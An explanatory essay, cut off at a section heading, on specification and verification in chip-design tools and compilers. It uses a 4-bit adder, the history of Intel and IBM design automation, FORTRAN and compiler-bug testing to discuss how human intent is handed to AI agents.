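# Specification and verification in chip design and compilers, and what they teach about giving goals to AI agents

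## What do chip-design tools and compilers automate, and what do they leave to people?

Electronic design automation is the use of software to design and check computer chips. A compiler is a program that translates the code programmers write into the instructions a processor runs. Both deal with very large systems. A modern chip can hold billions of transistors, the switches that make up a digital circuit, and as IEEE's *Design automation* points out, no human team could handle that many without automated help. So engineers describe the same system in several layers, each more detailed than the one above. People write the layers near the top, and tools translate each one into the layer below.

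An adder is a circuit or a line of code that sums two numbers, and it is small enough to follow through every level of design. Suppose a customer asks for one in a single sentence: "The block shall add two 4-bit numbers, A and B, and put the result on a 4-bit output, Y." Four bits can hold the whole numbers from 0 to 15.

### The adder on a chip

An engineer reads the sentence and writes a register-transfer level (RTL) description of the values the chip stores and the logic that updates them on each clock tick. In Verilog, one of the two main languages for this, the main line of the adder is `y <= a + b`. *A primer on digital circuit synthesis*, a chapter from the manual of the open-source tool Yosys, uses the same line as its running example. In the primer, this line counts as "behavioural", one level above RTL, and "RTL" refers to a version that separates the adder from the register. Engineers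 commonly call both RTL. The line describes hardware, though it looks like a step in a program. The adder works all the time, and a register stores its output at each tick.

A person decides nearly everything about the adder's behaviour here, including how wide the numbers are, whether they can be negative, and on which tick the answer appears. Widths are easy to get wrong. In an exercise from the university lecture *Day 2 · Combinational Building Blocks*, 5 + 12 comes to 17 if the result has five bits and to 1 if it has four.

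The next translation, synthesis, is automatic. It turns a higher-level description into a lower-level one, in this case the RTL into a netlist, which is a list of logic gates and the wires that connect them. The simplest netlist for this job is a chain of four full adders. Each adds one binary digit from A, one from B and a carry from the column to its right, then outputs a sum digit and a new carry, as in addition on paper. Chip factories offer full adders as ready-made parts. One example from an open library, SkyWater PDK's *sky130_fd_sc_hs__fah*, comes in three layouts. Given 5 and 12 (0101 and 1100 in binary), the chain outputs 0001 and a carry of 1 from the last column. That carry represents 16, but a 4-bit adder leaves its wire unconnected, so the result is 1 instead of 17.

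In a chain, the carry has to ripple through every column before the top digit is right. Yosys can instead use a building block that works out the carries ahead of time, which should make the upper bits of the sum arrive sooner, according to a comment in Libre-Chip's copy of the Yosys source. The engineer sets targets for speed, area and power, and the tool searches for gates that meet them, so no one has to make that choice by hand. Janapa Reddi and Tschand estimate in *Week 11 Part 1*, a course text on chip design, that the same RTL can lead to billions of different netlists. The netlist may be too slow, or a fault in the tool may produce gates that compute something other than what the RTL describes. Engineers guard against the second problem with equivalence checking, a proof that the RTL and the netlist give the same outputs for every permitted input.

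Next, during layout, placement tools give each gate a position on the silicon, and routing tools draw the wires between them through a stack of metal layers. Engineers still sketch the floorplan, which sets where the large blocks go. Failures at this stage are physical. On a chip that runs at 3 GHz, a signal has 333 picoseconds between clock ticks, and according to Janapa Reddi and Tschand, a single long wire can add 10 to 100 picoseconds of delay. If the sum arrives late, the register stores a wrong value even though the logic is correct. Other tools check the timing of every path, compare the layout with the netlist, and check its shapes against the factory's rules on how thin and how close together wires may be.

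The finished layout goes to the factory as a huge file of shapes. The factory uses it to make the masks, the patterned plates through which light prints each layer onto the silicon. Few decisions remain by this stage, but mistakes have become very expensive. A wrong width in the RTL ruins every chip made from the masks, rather than just one as a speck of dust can. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) puts a single set of masks for an advanced chip at tens of millions of dollars.

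### The adder in software

A programmer given a similar request would write something like `y = a + b` in a language such as C and choose a type for each variable. The type again fixes how many bits the variable has, and on most machines 32 is a more natural choice than four. The compiler automates the remaining steps.

The compiler first produces intermediate code, a uniform notation that sits between the many programming languages and the many processors. In LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler framework, an addition of two 32-bit integers becomes an `add i32` instruction. Much of the compiler's optimisation happens at this layer, where it can also mark the addition "no signed wrap", possibly without the programmer knowing. If the sum then overflows, meaning that it needs more bits than the result has, the program can no longer count on getting any particular number. The LLVM manual,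 as quoted in the forum thread *Question regarding nuw and nsw*, calls the result a "poison value". C compilers may use this mark because the C standard leaves the overflow of signed numbers undefined. A programmer who expected the sum to wrap around to a small or negative number can therefore get a program that misbehaves, even though the compiler has followed the rules.

In the last stage, the compiler produces machine code, the processor's own instructions. It chooses the instructions and the registers that hold the numbers. In the open RISC-V standard, *RV32I Base Integer Instruction Set, Version 2.1* defines ADD so that it drops any overflow and keeps the low bits. RISC-V's designers deliberately left out a built-in overflow check because software can do it with little extra work. For unsigned numbers, it takes one extra branch instruction after the addition. But either the programmer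 or the designers of the source language must ask for that check.

The definition of ADD also connects software and hardware. Compiler writers rely on it, and the chip designer has to meet it as a requirement, much like the customer's sentence about A, B and Y but more carefully worded.

### Two adders that fit the same sentence

The customer's sentence doesn't specify what Y should be when the sum is too large. Two 4-bit numbers can add up to as much as 30, but Y can only go up to 15. One engineer might write plain addition and drop the carry, so that the result wraps around. Another might use saturation arithmetic, which replaces any result above the maximum with the maximum. LLVM's *Documentation for the saturation addition and subtraction intrinsics* (2018) describes this method for software.

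| Inputs | Wrapping adder | Saturating adder |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 7 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 + 12 | 1 | 15 |
| 15 + 15 | 14 | 15 |

Of the 256 possible pairs of inputs, the two designs agree on the 136 whose sum fits into four bits and disagree on the other 120. A test that used only small numbers would not reveal the difference.

A strict reader might reject both adders, since neither 1 nor 15 is the sum of 5 and 12. But then no circuit with a 4-bit output could meet the requirement, and the customer presumably wanted something built. Which adder they wanted depends on what Y is for. If Y sets the brightness of a pixel, the wrapping adder turns some of the brightest spots nearly black. If Y is a position on a ring of sixteen slots, where slot 0 follows slot 15, wrapping is right and the saturating adder wrongly stops at slot 15.

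Intent is what a person wants from a system, including what they never wrote down. Here it includes bright pixels staying bright. A specification is a written statement of required behaviour, such as the customer's sentence. It is formal if it is precise enough for a machine to check. Verification means checking that a design meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification, or the finished system, is what people wanted. NASA's systems engineering guidance makes much the same distinction. Verification covers each "shall" statement in the requirements, while validation covers whether the product does its intended job in its intended surroundings. Barry Boehm's 1984 version, repeated in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, is easier to remember. Validation means asking "am I building the right product?" and verification means asking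 "am I building the product right?" Both adders pass verification against the customer's sentence, but only the saturating one passes validation for use in a display.

Writing a requirement in a formal language instead of plain English removes some of these problems, but not all of them. A formal language gives every expression a definite meaning, but the writer may have had a different one in mind. In *Modelsim addition bug*, a user of Altera_Forum wanted to add 1 to 255 and halve the result in Verilog. He expected 128, got 0, and thought the simulator was faulty. The simulator had correctly evaluated the expression he wrote. Another user replied with a passage in the Verilog standard that covers nearly the same case. Every number in the expression was at most eight bits wide, so the carry was lost before the result was halved.

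The same mistake went unnoticed for years in a program that had been proved correct. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a standard search routine that found the midpoint of a list by adding two positions and halving the sum. The computer scientist Jon Bentley published a version in the 1980s that he had proved correct. He described the crucial line as computing the average of two numbers, which is true of whole numbers in general but false of 32-bit ones whose sum overflows, so the bug came from the description and not from an error in translating it into code. Bloch's own version, in the Java library, had the same bug for about nine years before it broke somebody's program. The bug appears only in lists of roughly a billion items or more, a size Bloch says was inconceivable when Bentley wrote his book.

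Tools can at least flag a possible problem. For example, Altera's chip-design software prints a warning when a result has too few bits to hold a sum. Altera's *ID:13284 Verilog HDL or VHDL arithmetic warning* advises ignoring the message if the lost carry does not matter and widening the numbers otherwise. This is reasonable advice, but it leaves the engineer to decide whether the carry matters.

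More capable checkers raise fewer false alarms, but they still depend on designers to state what they intend. Chin, Sahin Basaran and Pamarthi, in *Arithmetic Overflow Verification using Formal LINT*, describe an adder at the chip maker Renesas whose two inputs can never exceed 7, so the sum always fits into four bits. A checker that looks only at widths still reports an overflow, while one that can prove facts about values clears the design. But the second checker also raises a false alarm when the designer means the numbers to be signed and hasn't declared them so. It calculates a range of 0 to 62 for one sum that the designer knows will stay between −8 and 6. Chin and colleagues recommend adding the declaration. A single keyword can sometimes record what the designer intended, but someone has to notice that it is missing.

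### Control from the top

In the case of the adder, an engineer turned the intent into RTL, and had to guess about overflow to do so. The tools then translated the RTL. People in the industry tend to describe design tools as translating intent itself, which overstates what the tools did for the adder. Wong and colleagues write that design tools "effectively translate human intent into manufacturable silicon", and Janapa Reddi and Tschand write that they "bridge human intent and physical reality".

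Such phrases imply that people stayed in charge as tools took over more of the work, because people still wrote the top description and checked the translations below it. This assumes that translation can be automated safely, so that the netlist matches the RTL and the machine code matches the source. It also assumes that the top description captures what people want. Either assumption can fail without the other. A translation can always be checked against the description it came from, but only people can judge whether the top description is what they want. In the display with the wrapping adder, only the second assumption fails. The tools translated the description correctly and an equivalence proof would succeed, but the picture is wrong because the description didn't capture what people wanted.

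The claim also oversimplifies what engineers do. Besides the top description, they provide the speed targets, the floorplan and the scripts that run the tools. They also don't write the whole description themselves. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 30 percent of the RTL in a typical modern chip is custom work, and much of the rest is licensed from other companies. They put verification at up to 70 percent of a project's total effort, depending on the design, and say that most of the engineering hours go into writing and verifying the RTL, the layer above the automated steps.

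An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and acting on its own results. Someone can give it the customer's sentence and get back a finished adder, so it looks like another layer on top of the stack. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the distance between informal requirements and precise program behaviour the "intent gap", and argues that AI-generated code amplifies this old problem to an unprecedented scale. An agent also leaves people less fixed text to inspect. According to *Agents as Software* (2026), an agent's "program" is no longer in a single body of source code, because prompts, plans, tool descriptions and rules about memory all shape what it does.

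A compiler translates `a + b` according to a language standard, which marks the cases it leaves open. An AI agent given the customer's sentence has to decide for itself what should happen on overflow, or notice the question and ask. It may well decide better than a hurried engineer would, since it is well known that brightness should clamp. But compilers and chip-design tools have always left such decisions to people. Is an agent with a goal another translator, whose output people can check against what they wrote, or has it taken over those decisions?

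## How did chip designers move from drawing transistors to writing descriptions?

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, came out in 1971 with 2,300 transistors, and its engineers did most of their design work with pencil and paper. The Pentium of 1993 had 3.1 million, and by then Intel's engineers described a chip in text before anyone drew its circuits. *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel*, by Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and two colleagues, describes this change. All four worked on the tools or the chips, so they know the details but have some reason to remember the tools fondly. They also warn that they may have misremembered some things. Their general claims are therefore worth checking against what happened at IBM and in the wider industry.

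Each major new processor had roughly four times as many transistors as the last, and Intel couldn't hire engineers at that rate. Instead it automated whichever task had become too painful to do the old way.

| Chip | Transistors | Mainly by hand | Mainly by tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4004 (1971), 8080 (1974) | 2,300; 6,000 | Circuits, drawn transistor by transistor | Storing and checking mask shapes |
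| 8086 (1978) | 29,000 | The same | The same, plus simulating small circuits |
| 286 (1982) | 134,000 | Translating RTL into schematics | Simulating RTL and schematics; simplifying a few blocks of logic |
| 386 (1985) | 275,000 | Datapath, input and output circuits | Simplifying control logic; placing and wiring its cells |
| 486 (1989) | 1.2 million | Datapath | Control logic, from RTL to layout |
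| Pentium (1993) | 3.1 million | Datapath | Control logic, as before; comparing datapath schematics with RTL |

### From the 4004 to the Pentium

Intel first made memory chips, and its first processor designers inherited the memory designers' tools. Engineers drew the circuits, and draftsmen turned the drawings into mask shapes on a computer. For circuits of up to a few hundred transistors, engineers could also calculate how voltages changed over time with a version of SPICE, a simulator from the University of California, Berkeley. Engineers rarely worked with logic gates. Intel used NMOS, an early chip technology in which a circuit works only if its transistors have the right relative strengths, and engineers used this property to build compact circuits that no simple gate symbol could represent.

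Intel's first attempt at a more abstract view failed because of those tricks. In the mid-1970s the company built a simulator that worked on gates, and the 8086's engineers converted their drawings for it. The gate models didn't match the circuits, and users had to sort through irrelevant timing warnings. After that, engineers wrote their own models in ordinary programming languages. One of the first, in 1978, was a Fortran model of the 8087, a companion chip for arithmetic. Someone had to read the transistor-level circuit diagrams to work out what to write, so the description came after the drawing.

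The 286 team reversed this by writing an RTL model first and translating it into schematics by hand. They then simulated the schematics and compared each signal with the RTL at each clock tick. The work was laborious, and they had to make every design change in both versions.

With the 386, Intel moved to CMOS, a technology whose gates give clean output levels whatever the sizes of their transistors. The old tricks now gained much less, and engineers could build the control logic, the circuitry that directs the rest of the chip, from standard cells, which are ready-made gates from a library. Espresso, a Berkeley program, simplified the logic. Another, TimberWolf, placed the cells by simulated annealing, which shuffles cells at random and keeps the changes that shorten the wires. Early on, it also accepts some that lengthen them, to avoid getting stuck in a mediocre arrangement. Gelsinger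 and his co-authors recall that the idea seemed "rather chaotic at best", but the results won over many early sceptics.

The 486 was a bigger leap because it reused much less of its predecessor. Its team of about a hundred people wanted to go from RTL to layout without drawing schematics by hand. C and MainSail, the general-purpose language used for the 286 model, weren't precise enough about hardware, and the team found VHDL, a hardware language that the US Department of Defense was sponsoring, "hopelessly complex". So Intel defined its own language, iHDL, and used it until 2005. A compiler broke the iHDL text into blocks of logic. MIS, an experimental program by Berkeley graduate students, restructured each block into a network of simple gates, and a further step replaced those gates with cells from Intel's library. Layout programs then placed and wired the cells.

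Gene Hill, who ran microprocessor development, had to decide whether to rely on all this or to pursue a conservative plan in parallel. He asked Gary Gannot, Intel's liaison in Berkeley, whether code written by students would be reliable enough for production. Gannot said yes, but he was a proud member of the MIS team and so not an independent judge. Hill took the risk, and it succeeded.

The new system handled only the control logic. Engineers still drew the datapath, the regular rows of adders, shifters and registers that numbers pass through, because they could make it denser and faster by hand. On the Pentium, the datapath became the bottleneck because engineers were still converting its RTL into schematics by hand. Intel automated only the check, using a program that proved the schematics equivalent to the RTL.

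### Checking came before synthesis

Gelsinger and colleagues write that this order was typical, because verification was the most painful problem at each level, and Intel dealt with it first and with synthesis much later. By their account, Intel's draftsmen had programs that checked mask layouts in the 1970s, but programs that produced layouts for a processor's control logic arrived with the 386. Engineers were simulating RTL in 1978 but did not synthesise control logic directly from it until the 486.

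IBM followed a similar path. *Design Automation in IBM* (Case, Correia and colleagues) dates the company's first checking programs to the mid-1950s. These looked for structural mistakes, such as a signal with no source. IBM's first automatic design program came later and worked out the wiring of circuit panels. *EDA in IBM* (Darringer, Davidson and colleagues, 2000) reports that in the 1960s IBM's engineers began using programs to check what a circuit computed, and that the company's logic synthesis program did not go into production until 1982. By then, engineers on the 3081 mainframe had also formally compared gates with their higher-level description.

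Commercial design tools appeared in much the same order. SPICE, which checks circuits, became freely available in 1972, according to Electronic Design's *From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled With Complexity* (2002). Layout checking was also an obvious early business, because the alternative was to pin large plots to a wall and have people hunt for errors. Gateway Design developed the Verilog language together with a simulator in 1984. The first versions of Design Compiler, the synthesis tool from the company that became Synopsys, date from 1986.

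The pattern holds for tools in daily use, but not for research. IBM's work on simplifying logic goes back to 1953, and several synthesis programs followed. Their running times could grow exponentially with problem size, and they produced a style of circuit that most designers no longer used. Some checking also came late. On the 286, Intel found most of the slow signal paths only in finished silicon, by stretching single clock pulses until the chip worked. Other manufacturers of the 286 soon sped up their own versions, and the embarrassment pushed Intel to start using programs to analyse timing.

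Still, building checkers before synthesis tools had a practical advantage. A checker is useful as soon as it catches some mistakes in a hand-made design, whereas a synthesis tool has to get a whole block right. Checking also led engineers to write the kind of text that synthesis tools would later take as input. The 286 team, for example, wrote RTL to have something to simulate. By the time Intel stopped drawing control logic by hand, its engineers had years of practice writing RTL, testing it and comparing circuits with it.

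### What designers had to give up

Automation also required designers to stop doing things that the tools couldn't handle. One restriction was synchronous clocking, in which stored values change only in response to a clock signal. Signals can flicker on their way through the gates without causing errors, as long as they settle before the circuit stores them. This splits one hard problem into two easier ones. Logic designers can check what the circuit computes without thinking about delays, and circuit designers can separately make sure that the slowest path settles in time.

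Intel's way of simulating such designs drew on *Introduction to VLSI Systems*, a 1979 textbook by Carver Mead and Lynn Conway. The Computer History Museum's *1966* credits the book with demystifying chip design for system designers. IBM adopted the same discipline, which made its simulations faster. According to Darringer and colleagues, simulators that evaluated a circuit once per clock cycle ran 10 to 100 times faster than those that followed every event within the cycle.

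Standard cells restricted designers in another way, because engineers could no longer shape each transistor. The cells all had the same height, with connection points where the layout tools needed them, so a program could line them up in rows. Their delays had also been measured, so another program could add up the delays. iHDL similarly restricted what engineers could write, because it was designed to contain only what a tool could turn into gates.

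IBM's engineers faced smaller versions of the same problem decades earlier. Case and colleagues describe early programs that restricted even where a block of logic could go on the page. The programs also required exact spelling in signal names, where human readers had coped with small differences.

Designers had to become more disciplined, but the drawbacks of discipline also shrank. Giving up clever circuits meant a bigger chip under NMOS, but the penalty was much smaller under CMOS. Similarly, layout programs became competitive with hand drawing only once factories could put several layers of metal wiring on a chip. The drawbacks could also grow again. In the 1990s, IBM's processor designers went back to designing individual transistors because they wanted clock speeds of a gigahertz, and the company then had to build a new set of tools to analyse and check those custom circuits.

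### Designers who wanted to keep control

Skilled designers at Intel disliked the new methods. Gelsinger and colleagues write that they didn't want to give up their habits, their control of details or their "wild creative 'rights'". Creating one cell library for the whole company became one of the most political jobs at Intel, because every project wanted some cells of its own. On the Pentium project, layout designers were given an editor that worked with symbols, but they kept drawing shapes in it as before. After some basic training and a few extra tools, their productivity tripled within weeks.

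EEJournal's *A Brief and Personal History of EDA, Part 4* retells a story from Aart de Geus, a founder of Synopsys, about a test of the company's synthesis program at the computer maker Sun Microsystems. The program had begun as an internal tool at General Electric. Sun's engineers supplied a circuit they had already designed, and within minutes the program produced one that was 30 percent smaller and 30 percent faster. De Geus says they first thought the result had to be wrong, because someone had slaved over the original for weeks or months. They took it away to check, and two or three weeks later they came back and said it worked. De Geus was selling the program, so he may have embellished the story over the years. But it's plausible that people came to trust such a tool because they could check its output without understanding how it worked.

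Their scepticism was sometimes justified. Intel's gate simulator of the 1970s was useless for the 8086, and automatic layout was worse than hand layout for a time. IBM found a sensible compromise early on. Engineers could fix particular pins or wires by hand, and the program would work out the rest around them. Case and colleagues call this an important principle of the system. It let engineers use an imperfect algorithm without giving up control of the parts they knew better.

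### Writing for the tool

Gajski (2003), in *Good Old Days*, a set of slides on the history of design tools, says that logic synthesis changed the designer's job from "do it" to "spec it". This is broadly right, but designers also put hints about the implementation in their specifications. Darringer and colleagues report that IBM's hardware languages originally described only what the logic should do, deliberately ignoring its physical structure. Once synthesis arrived, designers added structural information to "steer" the tool.

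Designers who didn't know how to guide a synthesis tool could get terrible results. In *High-Level Design In EDA*, Schirrmeister recalls a colleague in 1993 cursing a new synthesis tool because his design, which was supposed to run at 20 MHz, barely reached 50 kHz, 400 times too slow. The problem was in his Verilog. He was essentially a software engineer, and he had put a complicated nested calculation inside a single condition. That is reasonable in a program, but in hardware a signal has to pass through all of that logic before the next clock tick. He knew the language but couldn't picture the circuit his code would produce, and Schirrmeister thinks writing efficient RTL still takes much of that ability.

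People also had to say how fast the circuit should be. When IBM's team began its synthesis program in 1979, they decided that the program's output only had to meet the same requirements for speed, area and testability as hand-made designs, which weren't optimal either. Those requirements came from outside the description of what the logic did. On the 486, Intel needed a separate program to manage timing requirements. The program could generate some of them automatically, but others came from the rest of the system or from datapath circuits that engineers had tuned by hand.

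Synthesis could also be unstable. At IBM, a seemingly trivial change to a description could produce a completely different circuit, which wasted any tuning people had done on the old one. IBM later changed its tools to compare the new description with the previous one and leave the unchanged logic alone.

By 2000, Darringer and colleagues were complaining that models in hardware languages, which described implementations, "fail at capturing a designer's real intent". For the Power4 processor, IBM's architects had therefore written a more abstract model in C++, which was ready a year before the RTL. It let them measure performance and start verification early. People still wrote the RTL, and used the C++ model to compare with and learn from.

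### The level above RTL

The next step was to synthesise from a model of that kind. High-level synthesis starts from a program in a language such as C++ and produces RTL. For the adder, the designer who wrote the RTL chose the clock tick on which the answer would appear. A high-level synthesis tool determines this automatically, along with other details such as how many adders to build and when operations can share one.

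Researchers have worked since the late 1970s on generating circuits from descriptions of behaviour, and commercial tools existed by the 1990s, according to *Graph-Based ECO and Patch Generation for High-Level Synthesis* (2026). IBM began work on its own system in 1984. Others tried and then abandoned "silicon compilers", which were meant to turn a description of behaviour into a finished chip. Gajski lists them among the field's flops, remarking that "Everything can not be automated". In 2002 Electronic Design still expected design from pure behaviour to be the next stage, but Intel never adopted it for processors. Gelsinger and colleagues, writing well after the Pentium, say that RTL remained the starting point and that engineers used higher-level models only to define and verify the architecture.

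Part of the reason is that the results were often worse. *High-Level Synthesis of Digital Circuits from Template Haskell and SDF-AP* (2025) cites a survey of research since 2010 which found that high-level synthesis made designers about six times as productive. But the circuits were worse than hand-written RTL in both performance and hardware use, and the time saved in design doesn't make up for that in a processor bought for its speed.

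EEJournal (2014) adds that the technical problem is extremely hard, that companies have to rethink how they verify designs, and that designers and managers are uncomfortable with the change of mindset. That discomfort sounds like Intel in the 1980s. In Semiconductor Engineering's *The Evolution Of High-Level Synthesis*, a speaker recalls that many designers at the Japanese electronics company NEC refused to use a tool that worked until the company made all new employees take a class in it.

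Schirrmeister offers a different explanation. Earlier steps up in abstraction had all served hardware designers, who needed to fill ever larger chips. By the time of high-level synthesis, more than half of a typical chip consisted of reused blocks, so much of the work was assembling them and getting hardware and software to work together. Writing new blocks faster didn't help much with either task.

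High-level synthesis did find users, mainly among people who work with FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure after manufacture. According to another EEJournal article, Xilinx, which makes FPGAs, included a tool in its standard software at very low cost, while other suppliers charged high prices for theirs. An engineer who gets a poor result on an FPGA can try again within a few hours, without needing a new set of masks.

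Adoption is hard to measure because a project that uses C++ may not be synthesising anything from it. *Analyzing the capabilities of HLS and RTL tools* (2025) reports that in 2022 C and C++ were as common as SystemVerilog, the successor to Verilog, in FPGA projects, and about as common as VHDL in projects for ASICs, chips with circuits fixed at the factory for a particular use. But *FormalRTL* (2026) points out that ASIC teams also use C++ models as a reference for checking RTL, much as IBM did with Power4, so these figures may not mean that adoption is widespread.

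Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people in the industry, concludes that established RTL methods "remain essential". *From Pragmas to Partners* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues for high-level synthesis but acknowledges that good performance still takes a lot of expert tuning. For instance, the tools often can't report how many clock cycles a circuit will need when the program's running time depends on its data.

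AI agents may change the balance, because they have less reason to mind changing habits. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, Ding, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave two AI models the same nine design tasks for an FPGA, once in C++ with high-level synthesis and once in RTL. The C++ circuits were on average 2.3 times as fast. One task was to design a circuit that removes overlapping boxes from an object detector's output. An agent added two short annotations to its C++, and the tool generated 43,914 lines of Verilog. Working directly in Verilog, the same agent wrote 378 lines, and its circuit took about 15 times as many clock cycles. But the faster circuit used about 22 times as much of the FPGA's basic logic. The other model did better on this task in RTL, and each experiment ran only once, so the average matters more than any single result.

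Those 43,914 lines also help explain why human designers have been slow to adopt high-level synthesis. Ding and colleagues name two barriers, the inertia of existing practice and the difficulty of reading the generated RTL when it needs a precise change. They expect agents to overcome both. In their experiments, the best results came from agents that went on to edit the generated RTL, which raised the average speedup to 2.6.

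The most prominent recent example is Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI designed for running AI models. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says that AI helped the company get from initial design to tapeout, when the design goes to the factory, in nine months. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the team used an internal AI model together with XLS, an open-source toolchain that began at Google. The XLS project calls its approach high-level synthesis. Antmicro's *Accelerating digital block design with Google's XLS* (2023) prefers "mid-level", because XLS stops short of full high-level synthesis to avoid the known problems of that approach. OpenAI hasn't published the details of its design flow, so it's unclear how much of the chip came from XLS, and the project still had a date for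 freezing the RTL.

The team also told the conference that they hadn't started from a complete specification. It developed as they repeatedly measured, verified and changed the design. Major changes were still coming in on the day of the freeze.

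## Why did programmers come to trust compilers, and was the trust earned?

Programmers let tools take over writing machine code about thirty years before Intel stopped drawing control logic by hand, and they had similar doubts. In the early 1950s most of them wrote the processor's instructions themselves, often as octal (base 8) numbers. They called any scheme that did part of this work for them "automatic programming", and few people took it seriously.

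### From A-0 to FORTRAN

Grace Hopper, a mathematician who had programmed computers for the US Navy, wrote an early compiler called A-0 between October 1951 and May 1952. Her colleagues already shared subroutines, pieces of code for common jobs such as calculating a sine, and copied them by hand into each new program. Hopper (1978), in *Keynote Address*, recalled that programmers had to add a number to every address in the copied code and were "lousy adders". She said they were also lousy copyists, who could turn a B into 13.

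A programmer using the A-0 compiler wrote a short code word for each subroutine, followed by its inputs and results. A-0 then copied the subroutines from a library, adjusted their addresses and joined them, which programmers had previously done by hand. *The Education of a Computer* (Hopper, 1952) shows how a mathematician would break the formula e^(−x²) sin(cx) into five of these coded steps. Hopper expected a good library to cut programming time from weeks to hours.

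People told Grace Hopper that a computer couldn't write programs because it had no imagination. She replied that she could make a computer do anything she could "completely define". Compilers have largely proved her right, but complete definitions have been hard to produce.

A-0 was not really designed to produce fast programs, and most programmers cared mainly about speed. John Backus met a lot of scepticism when he proposed FORTRAN to his boss at IBM in late 1953. According to *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (Backus, 1981), existing systems slowed a computer down by a factor of five or ten. Their promoters had credited them with "almost human abilities to understand the language and needs of the user", but many turned out to be clumsy programs for clerical work.

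IBM had good reason to try anyway, since programmers cost a computer centre at least as much as the computer did, and debugging took up a quarter to a half of the machine's time. But the company's new computer, the 704, made the job harder. Earlier machines had spent most of their time doing arithmetic on fractional numbers in software, which hid inefficiency elsewhere in a program. The 704 did this arithmetic in hardware, about ten times as fast, so inefficient code would be noticeable. Backus's team believed that users might well reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones, so they made up the language as they went along and put most of their effort into producing efficient machine code.

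The compiler's output surprised even the people who had built it. In the fragments they studied, they found rearrangements that they "would not have thought to make as programmers ourselves". They also misjudged the schedule. They kept telling customers that the compiler was about six months away, and delivered it after more than two years, in April 1957. They had written that FORTRAN should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", so the first version did little to help users find their mistakes.

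FORTRAN's efficiency won users over quickly. By the autumn of 1958, it was producing more than half of the machine instructions for the 66 or so 704s in use. Backus naturally emphasises efficiency, which his team had bet on, but other obstacles to adoption mattered too. A speaker from GM Research recalls in *Transcript of Question and Answer Section* that programs of more than 300 to 400 statements typically cost too much to compile and recompile. Nearly all application programming at GM Research moved to FORTRAN once its second version let people compile a program in pieces.

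### What users relied on

A FORTRAN user could stop reading machine code because the source language had a definite meaning. The manual described all 32 statement types in 51 pages. When the team doubted its own rules, it sometimes left the decision to the user. An early plan let users mix whole and fractional numbers freely in a formula, with the compiler converting between them. The team dropped most of this plan, partly because it thought users should know when a conversion was happening and ask for it themselves.

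Users also relied on a compiler to turn the same source into the same machine code every time. When a compiler does this, recompiling a tested program doesn't invalidate the tests, and the compiler's developers can reproduce any bug a user reports. Users relied on the compiler to preserve the program's meaning too. FORTRAN's optimiser could rewrite a formula so heavily that it was hard to recognise, but the new version was supposed to compute the same thing.

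Nobody proved that it did. After the release, customers reported many bugs by telegram, letter and phone, and the team mailed back correction cards until late summer. Compilers earned trust this way for decades. This is reasonable evidence, but mostly about the kinds of programs people usually write.

### Testing compilers with random programs

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues looked for bugs by testing compilers on unusual code. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs full of odd combinations of loops, pointers and arithmetic. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a single number calculated from the final values of its variables. The team compiled each program with several compilers, or with different settings of the same one, then ran the compiled versions and compared their checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from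 the rest, that compiler was probably wrong, so the team didn't need to know the right answer in advance.

This kind of voting fails if the compilers share a mistake. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output. They suggest this is because most bugs arise in the intermediate code, which differs a lot between compilers.

Over three years, the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. They included 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the other major open-source C compiler. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler tested, including some used for safety-critical systems, both crashed on valid programs and silently produced wrong code. One version of GCC miscompiled a comparison so that 1 tested as greater than 255. Twenty-three of the GCC and LLVM bugs appeared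 even with optimisation switched off.

These counts describe the compilers of 2011. When the team ran a million random programs through successive versions, LLVM 2.4 miscompiled 7.5 percent of them and LLVM 2.8 only about 0.0002 percent. The second figure makes LLVM 2.8 look more reliable than it was, because its developers had already fixed many bugs that Csmith itself had found. Still, someone writing ordinary code was right to suspect their own program before the compiler. People who wrote operating systems, or generated code automatically, had less reason to trust the compiler.

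The team thought automated proof tools couldn't have caught most of these bugs, because nobody had written down precisely what the optimisations were supposed to do.

### A safety check that the compiler may delete

Csmith had to avoid generating programs that have no single correct result. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, actions for which it sets no requirements.

Signed overflow, the case from the adder in software, is one of them. Suppose a programmer wants to add 1 to a signed integer `x` but worries that `x` may already hold the largest possible value. On most processors the sum would wrap around to the most negative number, so the programmer writes a check:

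```
if (x + 1 < x)
    return ERROR;
```

The optimiser only has to preserve the program's behaviour in runs where nothing undefined happens. In those runs `x + 1` is always greater than `x`, so the condition is always false and the optimiser can delete the check. The program then carries on in the case the programmer was worried about. The programmer should have compared `x` with the largest possible value before adding to it.

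Yang and colleagues found that GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler all treated `(x+1)>x` as true for every `x`, but also computed the largest integer plus one as the most negative integer. The C standard permits both results, even though they contradict each other.

They also describe a real case from Native Client, Google's system for running untrusted code in a sandbox. During routine tidying, someone changed an expression so that it shifted a 32-bit number by 32 places, which is also undefined. As the language rules permit in such cases, the compiler turned one of the sandbox's safety checks into an instruction that does nothing.

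The C standard leaves such cases open for practical reasons. For example, ARM and x86 processors give different results for a shift that is too long, so a fixed rule would require extra instructions on at least one of them. But the freedom that makes code faster also let the compiler delete the programmer's check. A proof that the compiler follows the C standard wouldn't have prevented this, because the standard allows the deletion.

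### Proving the compiler correct

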